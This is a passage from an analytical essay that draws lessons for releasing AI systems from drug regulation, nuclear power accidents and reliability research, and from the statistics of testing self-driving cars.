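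Only the last requirement dealt directly with what had gone wrong in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors for "experiments" that hardly anyone supervised. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's complaints about waste. An accident can create enough support to pass a law without showing what the law should contain, and this could easily happen with AI.

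### Clinical trials as staged release

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. It then gives the drug to people in stages, and each stage has to produce good enough results before the next one begins. The typical numbers are roughly these:

| Stage | People taking part | What researchers mainly want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose people can tolerate |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common side effects |
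| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment |
| After approval | Thousands to millions | Rare or slow harms |

Drug trials are a staged release, which limits how many people an unexpected danger can reach. In March 2006 researchers in London gave an experimental drug called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers within a couple of hours. All six became critically ill but survived. An expert group later recommended giving such drugs to one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. People learned from this accident, as Altman hopes the AI industry will, but a limit on the number of volunteers had kept it small.

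A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. In the United States, manufacturers must pass on reports of suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients may send in their own. The FDA can respond by adding a warning, restricting the drug's use, seeking its withdrawal or requiring the maker to run another study.

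RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, was approved in August 1998. In the trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, too few for researchers to rule out chance. By July 1999 officials had received 15 reports of the same problem among children vaccinated after approval. They suspended the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it that October. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to look for this harm.

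### Vioxx and the harms that users do not notice

The harm from the painkiller Vioxx took longer to discover. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999, and its maker, Merck, promoted it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, those on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

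The trials before approval had missed this danger because too few people had taken the drug for long enough. Millions of people then took it, and the danger was still not obvious. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, because heart attacks are common at that age. Thalidomide, by contrast, caused malformations that were otherwise so rare that a few cases in one clinic looked strange. Researchers needed controlled trials and comparisons of many medical records to detect the extra heart attacks. A developer that releases a product early and waits for complaints will likewise tend to find the strange failures first, and may never hear about a fault that makes a common problem slightly more common.

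According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), many critics of the drug industry saw recalls like Vioxx's as a sign that industry money had compromised the FDA. During the same years, patient groups and investors complained that the agency was holding up innovation. Both complaints could be correct, since a regulator can be too lenient with some drugs and too slow with others.

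### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure whether patients had gained from the 1962 law. He first built a statistical model of how many new drugs companies had introduced each year between 1948 and 1962, counting new chemical formulas but not recombinations of old ones. The model's inputs were the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It matched the yearly changes fairly well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only about 16.

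Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. Mulligan (2022) gives the estimate's standard error as less than 2.5 drugs a year, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. As a check, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain, where the law did not apply. The American number fell by 54 per cent relative to the British number, somewhat less than the 66 per cent his model implied for about the same years.

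Fewer new drugs appeared after the 1962 law, and Peltzman concluded that it had kept out good ones along with bad, much as an arbitrary quota would have. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before the law, they would have prescribed new drugs eagerly at first and dropped them once the results disappointed. But the drugs launched between 1960 and 1962 had on average 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their categories after one year, and the same share after four.

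He then used prices and sales to estimate the consumer surplus from new drugs, which is how much more they were worth to patients than they cost. By this measure, the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year in drugs they never got, and about $50 million more because older drugs faced less competition. On pessimistic assumptions about waste, the law saved patients $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs, but he thought the real saving was less than half of that. The net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion a year Americans spent on drugs.

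McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) soon published a comment on the study in the same journal, and several of the study's steps are open to dispute. Thalidomide had frightened companies and regulators everywhere, so they would probably have become more careful after 1962 even without a new law. The model can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the law. The test based on market shares also assumes that doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug works, yet Vioxx sold extremely well until Merck withdrew it.

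Peltzman's data contain some evidence for the law. He counted the drugs that American Medical Association experts considered doubtful or no better than a cheaper alternative. These made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs launched between 1960 and 1962, but only 9 of the 94 launched between 1964 and 1970. He considered the difference too weak statistically to rely on. However, the FDA later completed a much larger review of products it had approved before 1962, when makers did not yet have to prove effectiveness, and found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. This is hard to reconcile with his view that useless drugs had been a trivial problem.

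The study also leaves out drug safety. Peltzman acknowledged that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, though he said a separate analysis of these made the law look worse. His 1973 figures are therefore evidence about the cost of proving effectiveness, but they provide little evidence about whether makers should have to prove safety.

### Delay and the size of the staff

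Critics of the FDA called the wait for drugs already available abroad the "drug lag". British doctors, for example, were treating high blood pressure with beta blockers years before the FDA approved one for that purpose in 1976. Because of this delay, some American patients died of strokes that the drugs would have prevented, though nobody knows exactly how many.

But some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from how much proof the FDA demanded. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines. A typical review then fell from about two years to about one, while the law still required proof of safety and effectiveness. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline more often had safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the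 finding. If AI companies are waiting for their models to be evaluated, the best way to shorten the wait may likewise be to hire more evaluators.

### The two errors

A regulator can approve a drug that harms patients (a Type I error), or reject or delay one that would have helped them (a Type II error). The victims of the first error can be identified, and their families can sue the maker or testify before Congress. When a patient dies of a disease while a good drug is awaiting approval, usually neither the family nor the doctor knows that the drug would have made a difference. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too cautious.

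AIDS was an exception, because the patients knew which drugs they were waiting for. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT, the first drug against HIV, after 19 of the 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, within four months of the application. In October 1988 about a thousand activists still protested at the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to other drugs. Patients who are less organised seldom get such attention. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, policy experts responded very coldly to several attempts to weigh the harm from approving bad drugs against the harm from delaying good ones.

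An AI company deciding whether to release its own product has the opposite bias to a regulator. It knows what revenue and customers it loses by waiting, while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. So if regulators are too cautious, it doesn't follow that AI developers are.

### Calculating the best threshold

Researchers can quantify the trade-off between approving worthless drugs and rejecting good ones. A drug passes a trial if the patients who took it did better than the others by a large enough margin. Regulators normally set that margin so that a worthless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and they use this threshold for almost every disease. A stricter threshold lets fewer worthless drugs through but rejects more good ones, unless the trial is larger, which takes longer.

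Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the approval threshold and trial size that minimise the expected harm to patients. They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Using US data on the burden of disease, they put the harm at 0.07 for the side effects of an ineffective drug, 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which patients usually survive much longer. They assumed that a drug entering the trial was equally likely to be effective or ineffective. They also counted the harm to trial patients who take an ineffective drug and to everyone who waits while a larger trial recruits.

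The best threshold was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, more than eleven times the standard one, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, about half the standard. The severity of the illness matters more than whether it is a cancer, since the best threshold for cirrhosis of the liver was 16.6 per cent. A later version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

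To see where the difference comes from, suppose that companies test 100 worthless and 100 effective drugs for each disease, using the trial sizes that Montazerhodjat and Lo found best (1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer). For pancreatic cancer at the standard threshold, 2.5 worthless drugs pass and 19.1 good ones fail, so the harm from wrong decisions is

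2.5 × 0.07 + 19.1 × 0.71 = 13.7.

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Disease and threshold | Worthless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, 2.5% | 2.5 | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| Pancreatic cancer, 27.9% | 27.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Prostate cancer, 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Prostate cancer, 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

With the lenient threshold, patients with pancreatic cancer would get 25 more worthless drugs but 18 more good ones, and the harm would fall by about four-fifths. If the FDA used the same threshold for prostate cancer, the harm there would rise to about 1.95, more than eleven times the minimum.

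The result for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 per cent worked, the best threshold would rise to 51.2 per cent. But most experimental drugs for this cancer have failed, and if only one in five works, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 7 per cent, still nearly three times the standard. A lenient threshold might also lead companies to submit more worthless drugs, because a 28 per cent chance of approval could make them profitable to test. The exact numbers therefore deserve little confidence, but the argument for treating the two diseases differently is strong.

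### Fitting caution to the need

The FDA already reviews drugs for serious diseases faster, and it may approve one on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, provided that the maker later confirms the benefit. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions of these programmes that the agency also relaxes its statistical threshold.

The same risk from the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield was easier to justify in countries where the virus killed more children. In the United States, rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year, so a vaccine that caused a bowel injury in one infant in 10,000 was hard to defend. Worldwide, the virus killed about half a million children a year, or roughly 40 of every 10,000 born. A vaccine that prevented even half of those deaths would have saved about 20 lives for every bowel injury it caused. But poorer countries did not adopt the vaccine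 after Americans had rejected it, and they had to wait until 2006 for its successors.

An AI developer would find it harder to adjust its caution to how urgently a product is needed, because the same general-purpose model might help one user search for a cancer drug and another write advertisements. The closest equivalent would be to give early access to researchers with an urgent purpose, and to keep testing the model before offering it to everyone. Cancer patients also accept a drug's side effects in return for a chance of living longer, whereas many victims of an AI accident would have had nothing to gain from the system. The FDA can tolerate a few mistaken approvals for pancreatic cancer because a bad drug harms only the patients who take it, and the agency can withdraw it later. The calculation does not support taking similar chances with a system whose failure nobody could reverse.

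## Nuclear power: whether accidents in complex systems can be prevented

The best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. Other researchers replied that some organisations do equally dangerous work for years with hardly any failures. Altman's prediction about AI sounds much like Perrow's about reactors, but Perrow concluded that people should abandon the most dangerous of these technologies.

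### Three Mile Island

In this type of reactor, water circulates through the core in a closed loop and carries its heat to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils. The steam drives a turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the loop from boiling, and a tank called the pressuriser, which contains some steam above the water, keeps that pressure steady. The core must stay under water at all times because, even after the nuclear chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel gives off enough heat to melt it.

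Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, probably because of a fault in the equipment that purified the water. The turbine shut down automatically and emergency pumps started, but a valve was closed on each of the emergency pipes, so no water got through. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operators missed the other.

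The closed loop was now losing heat too slowly, and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let out steam, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The pressure fell, and five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the valve's control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators believed the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

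After about two minutes, two large pumps automatically began to inject 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. According to the commission, this would have prevented any damage to the core if the operators had left the pumps alone. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and they had learned in training not to let that tank fill up, because they might lose control of the pressure. They cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

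The reactor was actually short of water. As the pressure dropped, water in the loop boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that no instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser.

More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that recorded them ran more than an hour and a half behind. After eight minutes an operator discovered the closed valves on the emergency pipes and opened them. This made little difference to the damage, but it distracted the crew from the leak. Soon after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, so the operators switched them off to protect them. At 6.22 somebody closed a backup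 valve and stopped the leak. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core, about half of which eventually melted. The steel vessel and the building around it held back almost all of the radioactive material, and the NRC reports that the small releases had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost all the failures in the Three Mile Island accident had already appeared eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. At Davis-Besse, a relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly reduced the emergency injection of cooling water, as the crew at Three Mile Island would later do. The Davis-Besse incident caused no serious damage because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of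 full power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

Several people understood the danger shown by the Davis-Besse incident. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the water would no longer have covered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, raised the same problem. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody had passed the necessary instructions on to the companies running similar reactors. American aviation had started a confidential reporting system the year before the Davis-Besse incident, but nuclear operators had nothing comparable.

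The staff at Three Mile Island had also had their own warning. The relief valve there stuck open a year before the accident, and the owner responded by installing the light that later misled the operators. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown whether it was really closed, but the company had not worked out what its operators would need to know the next time.

### Perrow's normal accidents

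In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, steam in the core raised the water level in another part of the loop, so the operators thought there was too much water when there was too little. A system is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to others and people have little chance to pause the process or find a substitute for what has broken. The operators could not switch off the core's remaining heat while they worked out what was wrong. But they had well over an hour before the core was seriously damaged, so their confusion did more harm than the speed of events.

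Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they could not have stopped it.

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow traces Three Mile Island to four failures, each of which the operators could have handled easily by itself. The number depends on how one counts, and the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), from the week after the accident, listed six. Small failures happen all the time, and if a complex system runs for long enough, some will combine in a way nobody planned for. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because it follows from the structure of the system, however rarely it happens. He distinguishes normal accidents from component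 failure accidents, in which one part breaks with predictable results. Component failure accidents are much more common and usually preventable.

The commission's findings make Three Mile Island a weaker example of an unavoidable accident than its fame suggests. The operators were poorly trained, engineers had described the problem in advance, and one clear instruction about the injection pumps would probably have saved the core. Perrow agreed that the people running the plant had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he claimed that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. Three Mile Island can't establish this, because the company running it had not tried hard.

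Perrow thought society should accept such accidents from only some technologies. In his book, he was willing to tolerate and improve aircraft and chemical plants, wanted tighter limits on some other technologies, and would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons because an accident with them could do too much harm. CAIDA's slide *normal accidents* quotes his advice from the end of the book to "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities". He later softened his view of reactors, telling IEEE Spectrum in *A Career That's No Accident* that people could make them safer than he had thought.

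### Organisations that rarely fail

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They started with air traffic control, a Californian power company and two US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they considered flight operations at sea the most extreme of the activities they had studied.

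Aircraft carriers are safer than their working conditions would suggest. Jets land close to fuel, weapons and other aircraft. Much of the crew is young and inexperienced, and about half the officers leave each year. The crew copes partly by training constantly and having several people watch the same operation. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the deck can stop a landing.

This last practice partly solves a problem Perrow raised. He argued that tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the trouble, and that an organisation can hardly do both. On carriers, the normal hierarchy runs routine work, but when the pace rises or something goes wrong, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan as explaining that this school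 does not assume people are perfectly rational. Its members think a well-designed organisation can make up for ordinary human weaknesses.

The example of these organisations also gives little support to the idea of learning from accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* says that researchers became interested in groups in which "the first error was the last trial". Such groups cannot rely on trial and error, so they search for small signs of trouble and rehearse their responses. An AI company imitating them would have to find most of its faults before they hurt anyone.

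Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But by 2015 the Navy had fewer and better aircraft, as well as angled flight decks, which let a pilot who misses the landing take off again without hitting parked aircraft. The totals therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from better organisation.

A more serious weakness of the research is that the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, so it could not tell whether organisations with bad records used the same methods. Air traffic control has since looked less impressive, because the FAA failed to act on warnings before the 2025 collision near Washington. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* also found a gap between the theory and what air traffic controllers do.

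### What each theory can explain

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticised both schools for defining their terms too loosely. Perrow classed commercial aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet they seldom crash, while mining, which he classed as much simpler, has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that miners mostly die in component failure accidents, which his theory does not claim to predict. But he admitted that he may have judged the complexity of some systems partly by how often they failed. If he did, his chart of complexity and coupling is not independent evidence for the theory. However, Perrow cites a later study of chemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling directly and supported his theory.

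The high-reliability school had a similar problem. Leveson and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, by keeping aircraft far apart and dividing the sky into separate sectors. It therefore shows that designers can often avoid tight coupling, usually by giving up some efficiency, but not that good organisation can overcome it. Perrow himself praised the separation rules for reducing coupling.

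The two theories disagree less than they seem to about whether accidents are inevitable. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 400 chance of a serious accident every year. A country with 100 reactors would have one about every four years. If better organisation made each reactor ten times safer, the country would have one about every forty years. Perrow would be right that an accident was bound to happen eventually, even though organisation had prevented most of them, as the Berkeley group holds. Whether one accident every forty years is acceptable depends on how much harm it does.

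Sagan studied the safety of American nuclear weapons to find out which theory fitted the evidence better. This case should have favoured the high-reliability school, because the armed forces could demand strict discipline and spend almost any amount on preventing an accidental explosion. Sagan was fairly optimistic at first, according to *Limites da Segurança*, a set of Portuguese lecture slides on his book. But he found many close calls in formerly secret archives.

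On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite appeared above the horizon, and they reported that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the air base at Thule, Greenland. The Air Force had kept bombers circling there so that their crews could confirm whether the Soviet Union had attacked the base's early-warning radar. If the B-52 had hit the base, officers in the United States might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack, so the flights, added as a safeguard, had created a new way for a false alarm to start a war.

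In the abstract of *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why safety is limited: extra safety devices often fail from the same hidden cause, one failure quickly leads to others, and members of the organisation have interests that interfere with learning. For example, an officer whose career depends on a good safety record has a reason to describe a close call as proof that the safeguards worked. Sagan's evidence on learning is a larger problem for Altman's argument than Perrow's theory is, because Altman relies on companies to learn from small accidents.

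However, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident. Leveson and colleagues observe that one can read the same close calls as luck or as evidence of strong defences. The right reading depends on how many safeguards were still working each time, which the historical record doesn't always show. Sagan showed more clearly how an accident could happen than how likely one was.

### INPO and the shared risk of an accident

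Before 1979, American companies that ran reactors had little reason to worry about one another's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, and public opposition grew even near plants with good records. Federal insurance law also required every reactor owner to contribute if the damages from an accident exceeded the plant owner's insurance. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because another meltdown at any plant might have closed them all.

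About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies. The team watches operators and maintenance crews, reports to the chief executive and grades the plant. INPO tells the industry's chief executives the grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. Plants also send INPO reports of failures and mistakes. Its staff pick out those that could happen elsewhere, send recommendations to every operator, and later check whether operators have followed them. If this system had existed earlier, the lesson of Davis-Besse would probably have reached Three Mile Island in time.

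Embarrassment in front of other executives did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO needed the NRC, because companies took their peers' criticism more seriously when a regulator could shut down their plants.

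In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By the early 2000s they produced about 90 per cent. A typical reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year to none in most years. INPO was not solely responsible for these improvements, because the NRC also tightened its rules, the technology matured, and owners closed some of the worst plants.

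The record on meltdowns is encouraging but not conclusive. The President's Commission said that American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) before Three Mile Island. Since then they have run for more than 4,000 without another core meltdown. If the risk had remained at one in 400 per reactor-year, the chance of avoiding a meltdown for 4,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 22,000. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a risk. If the risk had been one in 2,000 all along, that chance would have been about 14 per cent, and luck could reasonably explain the record.

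INPO also missed problems. In 2002, after more than twenty years of INPO inspections, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Davis-Besse, which had produced the most useful warning before Three Mile Island, had come close to a serious accident itself.

AI developers could copy INPO's methods more easily than its incentives. Most of the companies that founded INPO had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's accident may bring its rivals business. INPO also keeps its grades and reports secret to encourage frankness. An AI industry body that did the same would give the public little of the transparent reporting that Altman promised.

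### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The two worst accidents at nuclear power plants happened outside the United States, after people elsewhere had already learned some of the relevant lessons. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. The operators had switched off several protective systems and were running the reactor at very low power, where it was unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer.

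Soviet engineers had observed this effect of the control rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had also revealed problems with the design. The operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious these problems were, partly because Soviet institutions kept such information secret. This secrecy did more harm than the lack of contact with INPO, because foreign operators knew little about the faults and could not have warned them. In 1989 operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to carry out peer reviews and share event reports.

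Japanese operators belonged to this association, but it did not prevent the accident at Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011. A tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. The flood knocked out most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. French operators had improved their flood defences after water disabled safety equipment at the Blayais plant in 1999. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators required plants to prepare portable pumps and power supplies and told their Japanese counterparts about this, but Japan did not adopt the same requirement.

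Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it ordered further study instead of building higher defences. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, shut down safely, mainly because its builders had chosen higher ground. Fukushima was therefore avoidable, and Perrow regards Chernobyl as avoidable too. He blames many such failures on pressure to keep producing, investigations that protect powerful people, and companies' ability to leave the public to bear the harm. These causes can make preventable accidents about as regular as unavoidable ones, and a company that calls its accidents unavoidable has less reason to look for these causes.

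### The deaths caused by giving up nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident, Japan closed its other reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices had risen by different amounts. They estimated that higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, and that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. By their count, this was slightly more deaths than the evacuation around the plant had caused, and far more than radiation had caused. The estimate assumes that winter deaths would otherwise have followed similar trends across the regions.

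Germany closed almost half its nuclear capacity in 2011. In a working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that power companies replaced the lost electricity mainly by burning more coal, and that the additional air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Perrow's advice to abandon nuclear power is incomplete without an estimate of the harm from whatever replaces it. A chemical or power plant that people already rely on is also harder to give up than a new product. If an AI developer delays its next model, users can generally keep using the current one.

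### Perrow's framework applied to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, argue that Perrow's theory applies to AI and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. They point out that engineers used to build translation software in separate steps and could check the result of each one. A modern system uses a single trained model for the whole job, so a developing error is hard to spot. They also expect developers to connect AI systems to one another and to other machines, which would couple them more tightly.

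They add two features to Perrow's framework. AI is widely available, so an accident could start almost anywhere, whereas few people can build a reactor. AI is also incomplete, meaning that a model reaches only a certain level of accuracy and may fail on material unlike its training data. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time.

The comparison with reactors is strongest on complexity. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, people who use an AI model judge its internal state from indirect signs that can mislead them. The argument that AI systems are tightly coupled has become stronger since 2023, when Bianchi and colleagues acknowledged that few systems connected models together and thought that AI could not yet take on tasks it was not designed for. The AI agents of 2026 can act on other computers without waiting for a person.

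Most of their examples, though, are not normal accidents. They describe a man in India who starved after an automated system denied him food rations, and a translation program that turned "good morning" into "attack them". In each case one system apparently made a mistake and people acted on it, which is closer to a component failure. A model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time can cause harm without an unexpected combination of faults. They also say Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described, although Perrow denied that it was a normal accident.

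Connections between AI systems will not always spread failures. Perrow noted that computer faults at the start of 2000 mostly stayed isolated, which he took as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many had feared. But engineers had spent years preparing for that date. AI also has a weakness that those systems mostly lacked, because millions of people may use copies of the same model and one fault can affect them all at once.

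Bianchi and colleagues briefly dismiss the idea of abandoning AI because they think future prosperity depends on it. But Perrow also recommended reducing or redesigning dangerous systems, and Bianchi and colleagues give an example of redesign. If a language model controls a car, the software could ask the driver to confirm each important action, which would loosen the connection between the model and the brakes. This would work only for decisions that can wait for an answer, and drivers might start confirming everything without reading it. A developer could also keep agents away from equipment whose failure would endanger many people, but would give up some of the benefits.

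## Self-driving cars: what test miles can prove before release

A self-driving car detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and lasers, and its software steers and brakes without help from a person. Google began testing such cars on American roads in 2009, with a trained operator behind the wheel who could take over. Some states require permits, but no federal standard sets how safe the driving software must be before a company carries passengers, so the companies have largely decided for themselves when they had tested enough. Because they count their miles and crashes, we can work out how much more they would have learned by testing longer.

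### How many miles are enough

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that people drove. To show that a self-driving car is no worse, a tester has to rule out any higher rate. Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. If this chance is only 5 per cent, a car that dangerous would probably have killed someone by now, and the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below F. Solving for n gives

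n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a very small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. The same formula works in reverse. After n miles without a death, the highest rate that the tester cannot rule out is about 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Google's 55 cars had driven only 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, without killing anyone. At the same confidence level, that record could rule out only death rates above about 3 per 1.3 million miles, which is more than 200 times the human rate.

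One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. It takes far more driving to show that a car is actually safer than people, since the tester then has to distinguish two low rates from each other. Kalra and Paddock, who work at the research organisation RAND, also did the calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
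|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a car is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that a car 20% safer really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the tester wants 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. All the figures assume that the car stays the same throughout testing. But developers keep changing their software, and strictly speaking, the miles an old version drove provide little evidence about faults in a new one.

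### What simulation and minor crashes can add

One shortcut, based on the table, is to count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He also noted that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which a hundred cars could drive in a year. But his argument works only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A driverless car could have few minor crashes and still hit a person at full speed in a situation its designers overlooked.

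Developers also test their software in simulated traffic. Engineers can take a situation a car meets once in a million miles and run it thousands of times, changing the speed of another car or the moment a child steps into the road. Waymo (2023), which grew out of Google's project, included reconstructions of fatal crashes in its evidence of safety. Simulation is a good way to test whether the software can handle a known danger, but it cannot measure how often that danger occurs on real streets, and it leaves out dangers nobody has recorded or imagined.

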